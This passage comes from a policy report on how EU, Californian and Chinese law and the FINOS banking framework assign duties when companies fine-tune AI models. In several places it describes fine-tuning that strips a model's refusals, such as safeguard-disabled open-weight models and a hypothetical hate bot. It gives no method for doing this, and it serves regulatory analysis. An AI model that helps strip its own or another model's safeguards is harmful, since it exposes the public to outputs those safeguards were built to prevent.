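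A lower threshold wouldn't fix this, because compute is a poor guide to such changes at any level. The Commission's underlying test also has a gap, because a fine-tuner could remove nearly all the refusals of a model with 8 billion weights without making a "significant change" under any of the test's three headings. Refusing less does not make the model more general or more capable, and a model of that size is unlikely to pose systemic risk in the Act's sense.

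The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a modification that uses little compute but changes the model drastically as a new model, though it has not encouraged anyone to expect this. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions for the 10²³ threshold but contain no similar paragraph for the one-third threshold. The General FAQ states the one-third figure almost as a rule, saying that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

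Hacker and Holweg propose a second test, called compute and consequence scanning. A fine-tuner who exceeds the compute threshold becomes a provider unless extensive evidence shows that the change was insubstantial. A fine-tuner below the threshold carries out a structured review of what could go wrong, using tools from the failure analysis described earlier, and becomes a provider if the review finds that the modification creates major risks. The heaviest duties, those for systemic risk, would apply only if the change affected systemic risk.

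Their examples show how the test would work:

| Modification | Result under their test |
|---|---|
| Tuning on well-curated industrial data | Usually no new provider |
| Tuning on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses a named person of a crime | New provider |
| Training a chatbot on human ratings that ignore signs of suicidal distress | New provider |
| Changing the weights to disable refusals | New provider |
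| RAG over an ordinary company archive | No new provider |
| RAG over the files of a nuclear oversight agency | Probably a new provider |

The strongest reason for a second test is a case that the Commission's approach doesn't cover. An organisation could take a model with systemic risk, fine-tune it on hate speech from an internet forum, and release a hate bot. The fine-tuning would use too little compute to make the organisation a provider. The original provider might not know about the bot, and a chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg conclude that nobody would have to evaluate the result or reduce its risks.

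Hacker and Holweg's test works well when the danger is visible in the data or the purpose, but less well for accidental damage. Nobody reviewing the 100 examples in Guo's experiment for likely consequences would have found a reason for concern. A reviewer could instead reason that the risk is always foreseeable because fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals. But then almost every fine-tuner would have to run safety tests to avoid becoming a provider, which is close to the approach that Hacker and Holweg reject as too burdensome for small companies.

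The bank would be a borderline case. Its complaint files name people and describe their finances, much like the news reports in the example, and a model trained on them could output a false claim that a real customer owes a debt. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the bank was a provider, while another might disagree because staff check every draft. Using the Commission's threshold, both lawyers would reach the same answer in a few minutes.

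Predictability is the main argument for a simple threshold, and Hacker and Holweg accept that it is a strong one. A simple threshold is also easy to enforce, and small companies can apply it without laboratory testing. The capability profiles that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed would directly measure how a model's capabilities change, but they require testing that many fine-tuners can't afford, and nobody has yet chosen a cut-off for them.

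The threshold is also easier to defend because, for a model without systemic risk, becoming a provider mostly means writing documents. The bank would have to describe its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but none of this would limit how many harmful requests the model may answer. Making the bank a provider would therefore do little for a customer who receives a bad letter, and the simple threshold gives up less protection for these models than the experiments suggest. It gives up more for models with systemic risk, because their providers must carry out evaluations, and Hacker and Holweg's case for a second test is much stronger there.

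The section on modifiers in the final guidelines also omits a useful safeguard from the consultation draft. Under the draft, a modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if its training took the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Suppose a developer stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²³. The total is now over 10²⁵, but the second company has added only about 2% to the original compute. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting a training run between them.

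### A new purpose or a modified high-risk system

The rules described so far apply to models. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and these don't depend on compute. The strictest apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and software for sorting job applications as examples. Drafting replies to complaints isn't a listed use.

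Suppose the bank's lending team starts using the complaints model to estimate who will repay a loan. Nobody has trained the model further, but its new purpose is high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

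Commentators disagree about how little it takes to change a system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg think that an HR department becomes a provider as soon as it runs a few applicants through ChatGPT for a first screening, even if someone checks the results by hand. CERRE is less sure about milder cases, such as an employee who ranks the candidates herself but asks a chatbot to summarise their CVs. Draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 partly clarify the question. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that pointing a person to relevant information can count as preparatory work, which the Act may exempt, but recommending or evaluating a particular candidate can't. Under the draft, if a company presents the tuned model it sells as broadly useful and doesn't rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

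Fine-tuning has more direct legal consequences when the system is already high-risk. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system becomes its provider and has to arrange a new conformity assessment, although they needn't repeat tests on parts that the change didn't affect. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose.

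CERRE illustrates the difficulty with the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer adapts the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the tool each year on the latest applications, whether that counts is unclear, because the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups may change even though its purpose and type of data stay the same. The retailer could also use a setting the vendor provides to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which involves no training but might still change who gets an interview.

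A provider can avoid some of these doubts by describing likely changes in the first assessment, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. A broad description leaves more room for later tuning but makes the first assessment more demanding. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

The original provider has to give a new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider doesn't appear to have a matching duty to tell the original provider how it has modified the system.

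### When the high-risk rules start

Companies have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The EU amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, with publication on 24 July. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

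| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Full compliance for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

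Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

The new dates also mean that fine-tuning an older system could bring it under the rules. According to Mayer Brown, a high-risk system already in service when the rules begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with an older credit-scoring model could therefore stay outside the rules until it retrained the model in, say, 2028. This gives organisations a reason to leave old systems alone, even those that would benefit from an update.

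Whether a fine-tuning counts as a significant design change or a substantial modification is still a matter of judgement. The Commission plans to publish guidance on substantial modification, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but CERRE was still waiting for it in June 2026. Until the guidance appears, a company that fine-tunes a high-risk system should record why it considers the change substantial or not, and keep the test results that support its view.

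### Liability when the model causes harm

A company that complies with every rule about providers may still have to pay compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available counts as a manufacturer, but isn't liable for a defect in a part the modification didn't affect.

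Hacker and Holweg want product liability law to match the AI Act, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer. But a fine-tuner below the one-third threshold isn't necessarily safe from product liability. The Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. Hacker and Holweg would carry over the definition of "substantial modification" from the Act's high-risk rules, which contain no compute threshold. The alternative they consider comes from general product safety law and depends on whether a change altered the hazard or raised the risk beyond what the original assessment foresaw. Under either definition, a court could find that a very small training run was a substantial modification.

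The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. If someone fine-tunes a medical advice model and it recommends a dangerous dose, an injured user may have a claim. If our bank wrongly denies a customer a refund, she has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on other law, such as her contract with the bank or national tort law (the general rules on compensation for wrongful harm). The Directive doesn't cover discrimination or defamation either.

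Tort law usually asks whether a company took reasonable care, and courts may look to the AI Act's requirements to decide what counts as reasonable. Hacker and Holweg point to a 2013 German ruling on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested the word "prostitute" after the name of the former president's wife. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew about such suggestions, even though software had generated them. By the same reasoning, if a customer tells our bank that its model has invented a criminal record for him, the bank has to act, even though no person wrote the sentence.

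Hacker and Holweg would assign liability between the original developer and the fine-tuner according to who caused the harm. If the base model doesn't produce the harmful output in repeated tests and the tuned version does, only the fine-tuner would be liable. If the base model already had the fault and tuning made it worse, the injured person might be able to claim the full amount from either company.

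### California and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, counts fine-tuning differently. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

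Adding up compute in this way doesn't make every customer a frontier developer. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition of one. On the most natural reading, only the developer's own compute counts. Our bank would use about 10¹⁸ operations to tune a model with 8 billion weights, which is a hundred-millionth of the compute required. Tuning a model with a trillion weights would still take only about a millionth.

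The law requires more of developers who tune their own models. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the law sets no compute threshold for substantial modification. In the EU, by contrast, the original provider's tuning never creates a new model, though the provider must keep its documentation up to date.

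An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was closer to the EU's approach. It would have shifted duties to an outside fine-tuner who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

China's rules depend far more on the service offered than on who trained the model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, contain no compute threshold. They apply to organisations that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including those that build on another company's model. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

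The Cyberspace Administration of China distinguishes between national filing and local registration. In its announcement for 2024, it reported that 302 generative AI services had completed a national filing by the end of that year. Another 105 applications, which directly called a model someone else had already filed, had registered with local offices during the year. In the announcement, it didn't say which route a fine-tuned version should take. The phrase "directly calling" a filed model fits the use of an untuned model better than the use of one with new weights, so a fine-tuner would be wise to ask the local office before assuming the original filing covers its version.

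Organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public fall outside the Chinese measures. A drafting tool that only the bank's complaints staff can open would probably be exempt. If the bank used the same weights to run a chatbot on its website, it would be offering a service to the public.

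## Whether duties should fall on the original developer or the fine-tuner

Under the EU's rules, our bank can weaken a model's refusals without taking on a provider's duties, and the original developer may never find out. Lawmakers who want to close this gap have to decide whom to regulate. Williams and colleagues set out three options for the EU and the UK. Governments could put duties on downstream developers, require upstream developers to limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. They could also combine these options.

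The choice is hard because neither party sees the whole risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers usually have more expertise and money, while downstream companies know more about how people will use the product. The developer of the bank's base model knows how it trained the refusals but has never seen a complaint file. The bank knows its customers but may not know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

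### Rules for the fine-tuner

Duties on fine-tuners would let a regulator act against whoever made the dangerous change. Suppose a company strips the refusals from an open-weight model and sells the result. If only the original developer has duties, the regulator has none to enforce against the company, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. Well-meaning firms would also know what the law requires of them.

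Williams and colleagues list possible duties, including registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, running new safety tests and reporting incidents. They would scale these duties to the size of the change, so a fine-tuner might only have to show that its version stays within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

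Duties on fine-tuners would do little about people who mean to break the law or don't realise that it applies to them. A regulator would have thousands of firms to watch. Some of these firms can use their model only through a provider's service and can't inspect its weights. If every firm needed a safety case, there might not be enough qualified people to write them, and regulators would have less time to read each one.

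Small firms would suffer most, since a safety test costs a start-up about as much as it costs a multinational. Williams and colleagues expect some to leave the market and others to ignore the rules and hope to avoid detection. *Recital 109* of the EU's AI Act allows simpler ways to comply for small companies that become providers.

### Rules for the original developer

There are far fewer upstream developers, and they can better afford the work. Many already monitor their customers, limit fine-tuning and test how much a modification could add to a model's abilities. A law would extend these habits to developers who don't have them. But several of the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest depend on how the developer releases the model:

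| Duty on the original developer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release how modifications could raise the risk | Works | Works |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Works | Works |
| Tell fine-tuners which changes are risky | Works | Works if they read it |
| Check who the customer is | Works | Covers only the first person to download |
| Limit or screen fine-tuning | Works in part | Fails |
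| Monitor use and withdraw access | Works | Fails |

A safety margin means treating a model as more dangerous than its test results suggest. If a model falls just short of being able to help with a biological weapon, the developer assumes that someone will fine-tune it to do so, and adds protection accordingly.

The failures in the last column occur because a developer that releases a model openly gives up control of the interface between user and model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), customer checks, filters on a service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all require that control, so more of the work has to happen before release. OpenAI did some of this work before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 by assessing how well they resisted tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)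 reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The loss of safeguards matters more when an open model is that close to the frontier.

Even for hosted models, nobody can foresee every modification. A developer could also dodge a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning, unless the law treated the two companies as one.

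If duties fell on the original developer, small firms would avoid the paperwork but could lose access to fine-tuning, because a developer answerable for every customer's fine-tuning may find it cheapest to forbid it. The developer may also keep customers' chat logs for longer to prove that it monitored their use. Our bank would dislike that because its prompts contain people's letters.

Developers can shift some of the risk to fine-tuners by contract. Orrick suggests licence terms that restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do, or that make the customer cover any fine the developer receives because of the customer's breach. Such terms could work for a commercial model, but the developer of an open-source model that uses them may lose its exemptions under the AI Act, which require a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. Licence restrictions are also hard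 to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Courts and voluntary guidance

Courts apply tort law after harm has happened, so it can cover dangerous modifications that no regulator predicted. It also costs small firms little in advance, although a single large claim could ruin one.

Liability is hard to prove. A customer who loses money because of a bad letter probably doesn't know that a model drafted it, let alone that the bank had tuned the model. In most cases she would have to show who was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit their untuned models, so that a court could check whether the fault was there before tuning. New legislation could let a court presume that a developer who had deposited nothing was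 at fault, unless the developer showed otherwise.

Contracts also affect who pays. A start-up that accepts a large provider's standard terms may agree to cover harm that it could not have prevented. Some proposals would protect small developers from such liability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, from liability when others misuse them.

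A complete shield from liability, though, would give the original developer less reason to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce it, exempting one of them from liability gives that party a reason to do too little.

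Voluntary guidance is the quickest of these measures, and governments can use it to try out requirements before making them law. Williams and colleagues would advise fine-tuners to choose base models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents. A fine-tuner that suspects it has raised the risk should assess the model and deploy it only once the risk is acceptable. A small firm could use such guidance to press a large developer for information. But firms can ignore the guidance, and many voluntary frameworks barely mention fine-tuning.

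### Which fine-tuners to regulate

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone now. They say any regulation of upstream developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and impose duties on some downstream developers if the other measures prove insufficient.

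The hard part is choosing which ones. A good criterion would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not catch too many people. Williams and colleagues go through more than a dozen, and none does all of this:

| Criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The firm's revenue or staff | Says little about risk |
| Computing used for the modification | Misses small runs that remove safeguards |
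| Amount of training data | Misses the same small runs |
| Data about chemical, biological or nuclear materials | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
| Changes to safety features | Doesn't show how large the change was |
| Gain in the model's abilities | Requires testing, and only after the change |

They therefore combine several in a sequence of questions:

1. Is the original model regulated? If it isn't, the fine-tuner has no duties.
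2. Did the fine-tuner significantly alter the safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, duties apply.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the risk could now be unacceptable? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a great deal of computing.

A fine-tuner covered by either of the last two questions would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by restricting where the model runs.

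They suggest initially setting the computing threshold for fine-tuners as high as 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under regulation. If the threshold for original models were 10²⁵ FLOP, a fine-tuner would reach its own at 10²⁴, about a million times what our bank would use on a model with 8 billion weights. Most cases would therefore have to be decided on the other questions.

The word "knowingly" is a problem because a firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals won't know it has done so unless it tests for it. A bank that runs a regression test and finds a drop in refusals would have to register if it kept the model, while a competitor that never tested the same model might not. Lawmakers could fix this by asking what the fine-tuner knew or should have known, and by naming a short test that every fine-tuner of a regulated model has to run.

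Waiting for evidence of harm has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. If nobody has to record which models are modified versions, verifiable cases may stay scarce even if harm is common. Simple registration would help regulators find out how much harm modified models cause, which is a good argument for introducing it earlier than Williams and colleagues propose, at least for the most capable models.

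### Generic drugs and modified aircraft

Regulators in other industries have long overseen companies that change someone else's product. A maker of generic drugs must show the regulator that its version is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, strength and form. In the EU and the UK, a company can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major one.

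Similarly, in aviation, a company that designs new wingtips to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate before anyone can fit them to a certified aircraft. It has to test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft, not only whether they are well made. Changes with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength or reliability count as minor, while a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate.

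Williams and colleagues draw two lessons from this. A fine-tuner could have to show that its model meets the original's safety standard, and small changes could face lighter checks than large ones. The first lesson carries over well, since a regression test does the same thing, provided the regulator requires equivalence only in safety. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model, so the two versions can't be equivalent in everything.

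The second is much harder to apply. An engineer can calculate what a new wingtip does to an aircraft's weight and balance, but nobody can yet calculate how fine-tuning will affect a model's refusals. Even tiny fine-tuning runs can remove most refusals, so a regulator who sorted modifications by size would miss some of the worst ones.

Both systems also rely on a regulator having approved the original and being able to find the modified copies. A drug company needs a factory to make each new batch, and an illegally modified aircraft is hard to hide because of its size. Someone who modifies an open-weight model can copy it at almost no cost and publish it anonymously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Several parties in different countries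 can modify the same model in turn.

The number of models is also an obstacle. Requiring approval for just 1% of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face in early 2025 would have meant 9,000 reviews, about six times the number of AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared by June 2026.

Williams and colleagues also consider chemicals and food. Under EU law, suppliers of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives, such as ammonium nitrate, must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could do the same. The check would achieve less with open weights, because one approved buyer could pass copies of the model to everyone else, whereas ammonium nitrate is used up.

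EU food companies must record whom they bought from and whom they sold to. A fine-tuner could likewise record which base model it used, but once it publishes the weights, it can't list everyone who has them.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

It might seem that regulating the fine-tuner alone would at least do no harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that it can. Their model has two firms, a generalist that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it. In the simplest version, each firm only decides how much to invest in safety:

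1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist raises safety from zero to $\beta_0$, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises it further, to $\beta_1$, or drops out.
5. The firms sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

Their payoffs are

$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

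where $U_G$ is the generalist's payoff, $U_D$ the specialist's, and $\delta$ the generalist's share of the revenue. Revenue is $r$ for each unit of final safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of investing. Because costs grow with the square of the investment, each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

In the worked case, $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are all 1. With no regulation, the firms share the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50. Each firm then earns $0.5 \times 0.50 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$.

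Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeded. Suppose the shares stay equal and the generalist invests nothing. Before the rule, this would have been a mistake, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist would have earned only 0.125. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself. It earns $0.245 - 0.49^2 = 0.0049$, barely better than dropping out. The generalist earns 0.245 without investing anything, and the product ends up less safe than it was with no rule.

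Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate their revenue shares after learning the rule and choose the split with the highest combined payoff. The generalist then takes 87.75% of the revenue and invests 0.245. Its payoff almost doubles, from 0.1875 to 0.36995, while the specialist's falls to zero. Safety is again 0.49. The table compares this result with those under other rules. Rows marked with an asterisk use the same formulas but hold the shares equal.

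| Minimum safety level | Generalist invests | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.49* | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist 0.49, shares renegotiated | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.36995 | 0 |
| Specialist 1* | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but when the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss that can approach a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some rule of this kind lowers safety.

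In this model, a strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist leaves the specialist with nothing. Rules on both firms achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than having no rule. This is because each firm would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a law. This is a better argument for shared duties than fairness alone, and it applies directly to small firms, which are usually the specialists.

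The proof assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that costs rise steeply enough. It also assumes that the generalist moves first, knowing the rule and how the specialist will respond, and that the specialist either complies fully or drops out. Laufer and colleagues relaxed one simplification by adding performance as a second quality. In 49,686 simulated games, they again found that the rule backfired when the specialist's minimum was just below the unregulated level of safety.

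Two other assumptions fit fine-tuning badly. The first is that the firms share revenue, so the theorem doesn't cover a developer who gives away its weights and earns nothing from the fine-tuner. The second is that the specialist can only add to the safety it receives, but in the experiments on refusals, fine-tuners often reduced safety without meaning to. If a specialist can undo the generalist's work, a minimum safety level for the original model guarantees little about the tuned one, and somebody still has to test the final version. The economic model is therefore useful as a warning about incentives, but regulators can't use it to estimate how much safety a particular rule would gain or lose.

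### Responsibility for what each party controls

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing project Drupal, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the original developer's decision to release a model. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his site dri.es, he argues that harm usually depends on later choices, such as which data and tools a product can access and whether a person has to approve its actions. He thinks whoever makes each choice should answer for it. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for showing where a file came from, product builders for permissions and human checks, and users for deliberate misuse.

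Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software but has changed his mind, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers the example of cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

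If our bank wrongly denies a refund, the original developer could hardly have prevented it, because the bank chose the complaint files, wrote the system prompt and decided how carefully staff would check the drafts. Hacker and Holweg take a similar view of tort law, in which each company should do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system.

But having control doesn't mean knowing how to use it. The bank controls its adapter completely, yet the original developer knows much more about how fine-tuning weakens refusals. The developer could warn of the risk with little effort, so it should have to, even though it doesn't control the bank's training run. The principle also assumes that someone can find the person in control. Drivers can be traced by their licence plates, but a fraudster running an open-weight model at home has no such identifier.

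For open weights, the argument from control supports placing duties on the original developer, because its control ends at release. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, but he would let a government block it only on clear evidence that release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected that one eventually would be.

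His test is reasonable for such a drastic step, but the evidence should cover fine-tuned versions as well as the model the developer plans to publish.

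## Why a first framework leaves fine-tuning out, and what that costs

An industry group can publish voluntary guidance long before lawmakers agree on who should test a fine-tuned model, but the first version often leaves fine-tuning out. A well-documented case is the AI Governance Framework of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, a non-profit whose members include Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Microsoft and Google Cloud. In the latest version, FINOS (2026) says fine-tuning is "out of scope for many frameworks" but doesn't name any, so it is hard to say how common the omission is.

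### How the FINOS framework grew

FINOS published the first draft of its AI governance framework on 1 October 2024. According to CIO Dive, the working group limited the draft to internal use of ready-made generative AI tools that receive extra information through RAG and connect to an external hosted service. Seven weeks earlier, *FINOS AI Governance Framework* (van den Bulk, 2024), a post on the blog of a company that helped to write the framework, had described the same set-up as "reductionist by design". The post also excluded checks on the quality of a model's answers for the time being, and it didn't mention fine-tuning.

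Our bank's drafting tool would have fitted this description if the bank had used only RAG, because only staff use the tool, the model is ready-made, and the fee table sits in a document store. Fine-tuning the model would have put the tool out of scope, even though a diagram of it would look the same.

FINOS (2024) counted 15 risks and 15 controls in the draft, although CIO Dive counted 14 and 16. In May 2025, the framework became a separate open project. Eberhardt (2025) presented it in *New Project Announcement* on behalf of five maintainers from banks and technology firms. The later figures in the table come from FINOS (2025), version 3 itself, and Scott Logic (2025), whose technology chief leads the project.

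| Version | Date | What it covered or added | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 October 2024 | Ready-made models with RAG and a hosted service | 15 risks, 15 controls |
| 1.0 | 23 June 2025 | Supply-chain poisoning, reliance on a few models, links to the EU AI Act | 18 risk categories, 17 controls |
| 2.0 | 21 October 2025 | AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks | 10 more risks |
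| 3 | 26 October 2026 | An update on US bank guidance, among other changes | 24 risks |

The totals don't add up, presumably because FINOS has merged or dropped some entries. The risk numbers in version 3 go up to 30, with six gaps.

*FINOS AI Governance Framework v2.0* (Borella, 2025) lists the next priorities as keeping up with regulation, more work on agents, closer links with FINOS's cloud controls, and example designs, but does not mention fine-tuning among them.

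Fine-tuning appears in ten of the 24 risk entries in version 3. Several concern attackers or suppliers, such as someone who plants bad examples in the training data. Others concern a bank's own fine-tuning. FINOS warns that training on a bank's own data embeds sensitive information in the model, and that staff might use a model tuned for marketing emails to give legal advice. But FINOS doesn't warn in any of the 24 entries that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, which Qi and colleagues had reported in 2023. The closest it comes is a link to a paper on keeping models aligned after fine-tuning.

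### The reasons FINOS gave for a narrow start

FINOS's project description, *AI Governance Framework*, gives three principles: taking a subset of the problem to deliver something useful early, reusing the risk frameworks that banks already have, and applying threat modelling to chosen uses. An earlier copy, Citi's *AI Readiness*, has the same three. Neither document mentions fine-tuning, so applying FINOS's reasons for starting small to fine-tuning is an inference.

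Starting with a subset made sense in 2024. The working group began in April, and Citi's copy lists a core team of eight people from five companies. FINOS's executive director, Gabriele Columbro, told CIO Dive that the lack of a compliance framework was the main obstacle to using generative AI in finance. Adding a chapter on training might have delayed advice on the tools banks were already trying out.

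Lack of time is a poor explanation for why version 3, two years later, still leaves out fine-tuning. Its control on agents' permissions is detailed enough to include advice on how Windows passes arguments to batch files, so there was room for a page on fine-tuning.

Threat modelling is a better reason for a narrow scope. An analyst draws the parts of a system and the data that moves between them, asks what could go wrong with each movement, and looks for a control that addresses it. This requires a definite design. Suppose a bank faces five yes-or-no choices: whether to use a hosted model, add RAG, fine-tune, let customers use the tool, and let the model act as an agent. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible designs, far too many for eight people to analyse.

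But they could have analysed one basic design and then each addition to it, as FINOS's contributors did for agents. Tetrate (2025), a software company that worked on the framework's second version, describes a new reference architecture with six more pairs of risks and controls.

A diagram for fine-tuning would probably be simpler. At our bank, complaint files go into a training job, the job produces an adapter, an engineer puts it in a store, and the live tool loads it from there. Private details can enter the weights at the first step, and the model's refusals can weaken during the second. Somebody can mislabel or replace the adapter in the store, and the tool can load a version that nobody has tested. Separate diagrams would miss some combinations, such as an agent that runs on a fine-tuned model, but they would catch the main problems.

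### Whether existing model-risk rules fill the gap

FINOS's plan to reuse existing frameworks suggests another possible reason for leaving fine-tuning out. Banks have long had to manage the risks of their statistical models, so a bank that trains a language model might already have a suitable process for checking it.

FINOS doesn't seem to have believed this. In the same project description, it writes that banks' frameworks for managing AI models "aren't compatible" with the new generative ones. It also promises to cover both models that a bank uses over the internet and models that it develops entirely in-house. A fine-tuned model doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a supplier built it and the bank then trained it further.

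In October 2024, a US bank could still have argued that the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk covered its fine-tuned model. It could no longer do so after 17 April 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three main US bank regulators, rescinded that guidance. Its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), confirms that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" of the replacement. FINOS reports the exclusion in version 3 but wrongly describes the 2011 guidance as still in force for traditional models, which the new guidance now covers.

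The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", so the bank's drafting tool, which produces letters, might fall outside it even without the exclusion. The lending team could fine-tune a language model to estimate each applicant's probability of default, but that model might still count as generative AI and be excluded. The OCC's bulletin doesn't address this case.

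In the UK, by contrast, FINOS reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, treats generative AI as part of model risk management. A bank with offices in both cities could therefore have to validate a tuned model under model-risk rules in London but not in New York. A framework for international use can't rely on such rules to cover the fine-tuning it leaves out.

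The US guidance also has limited force. Regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. So even if it covered generative AI, a smaller bank might reasonably decide that it had little bearing on a complaints model.

### Other possible reasons

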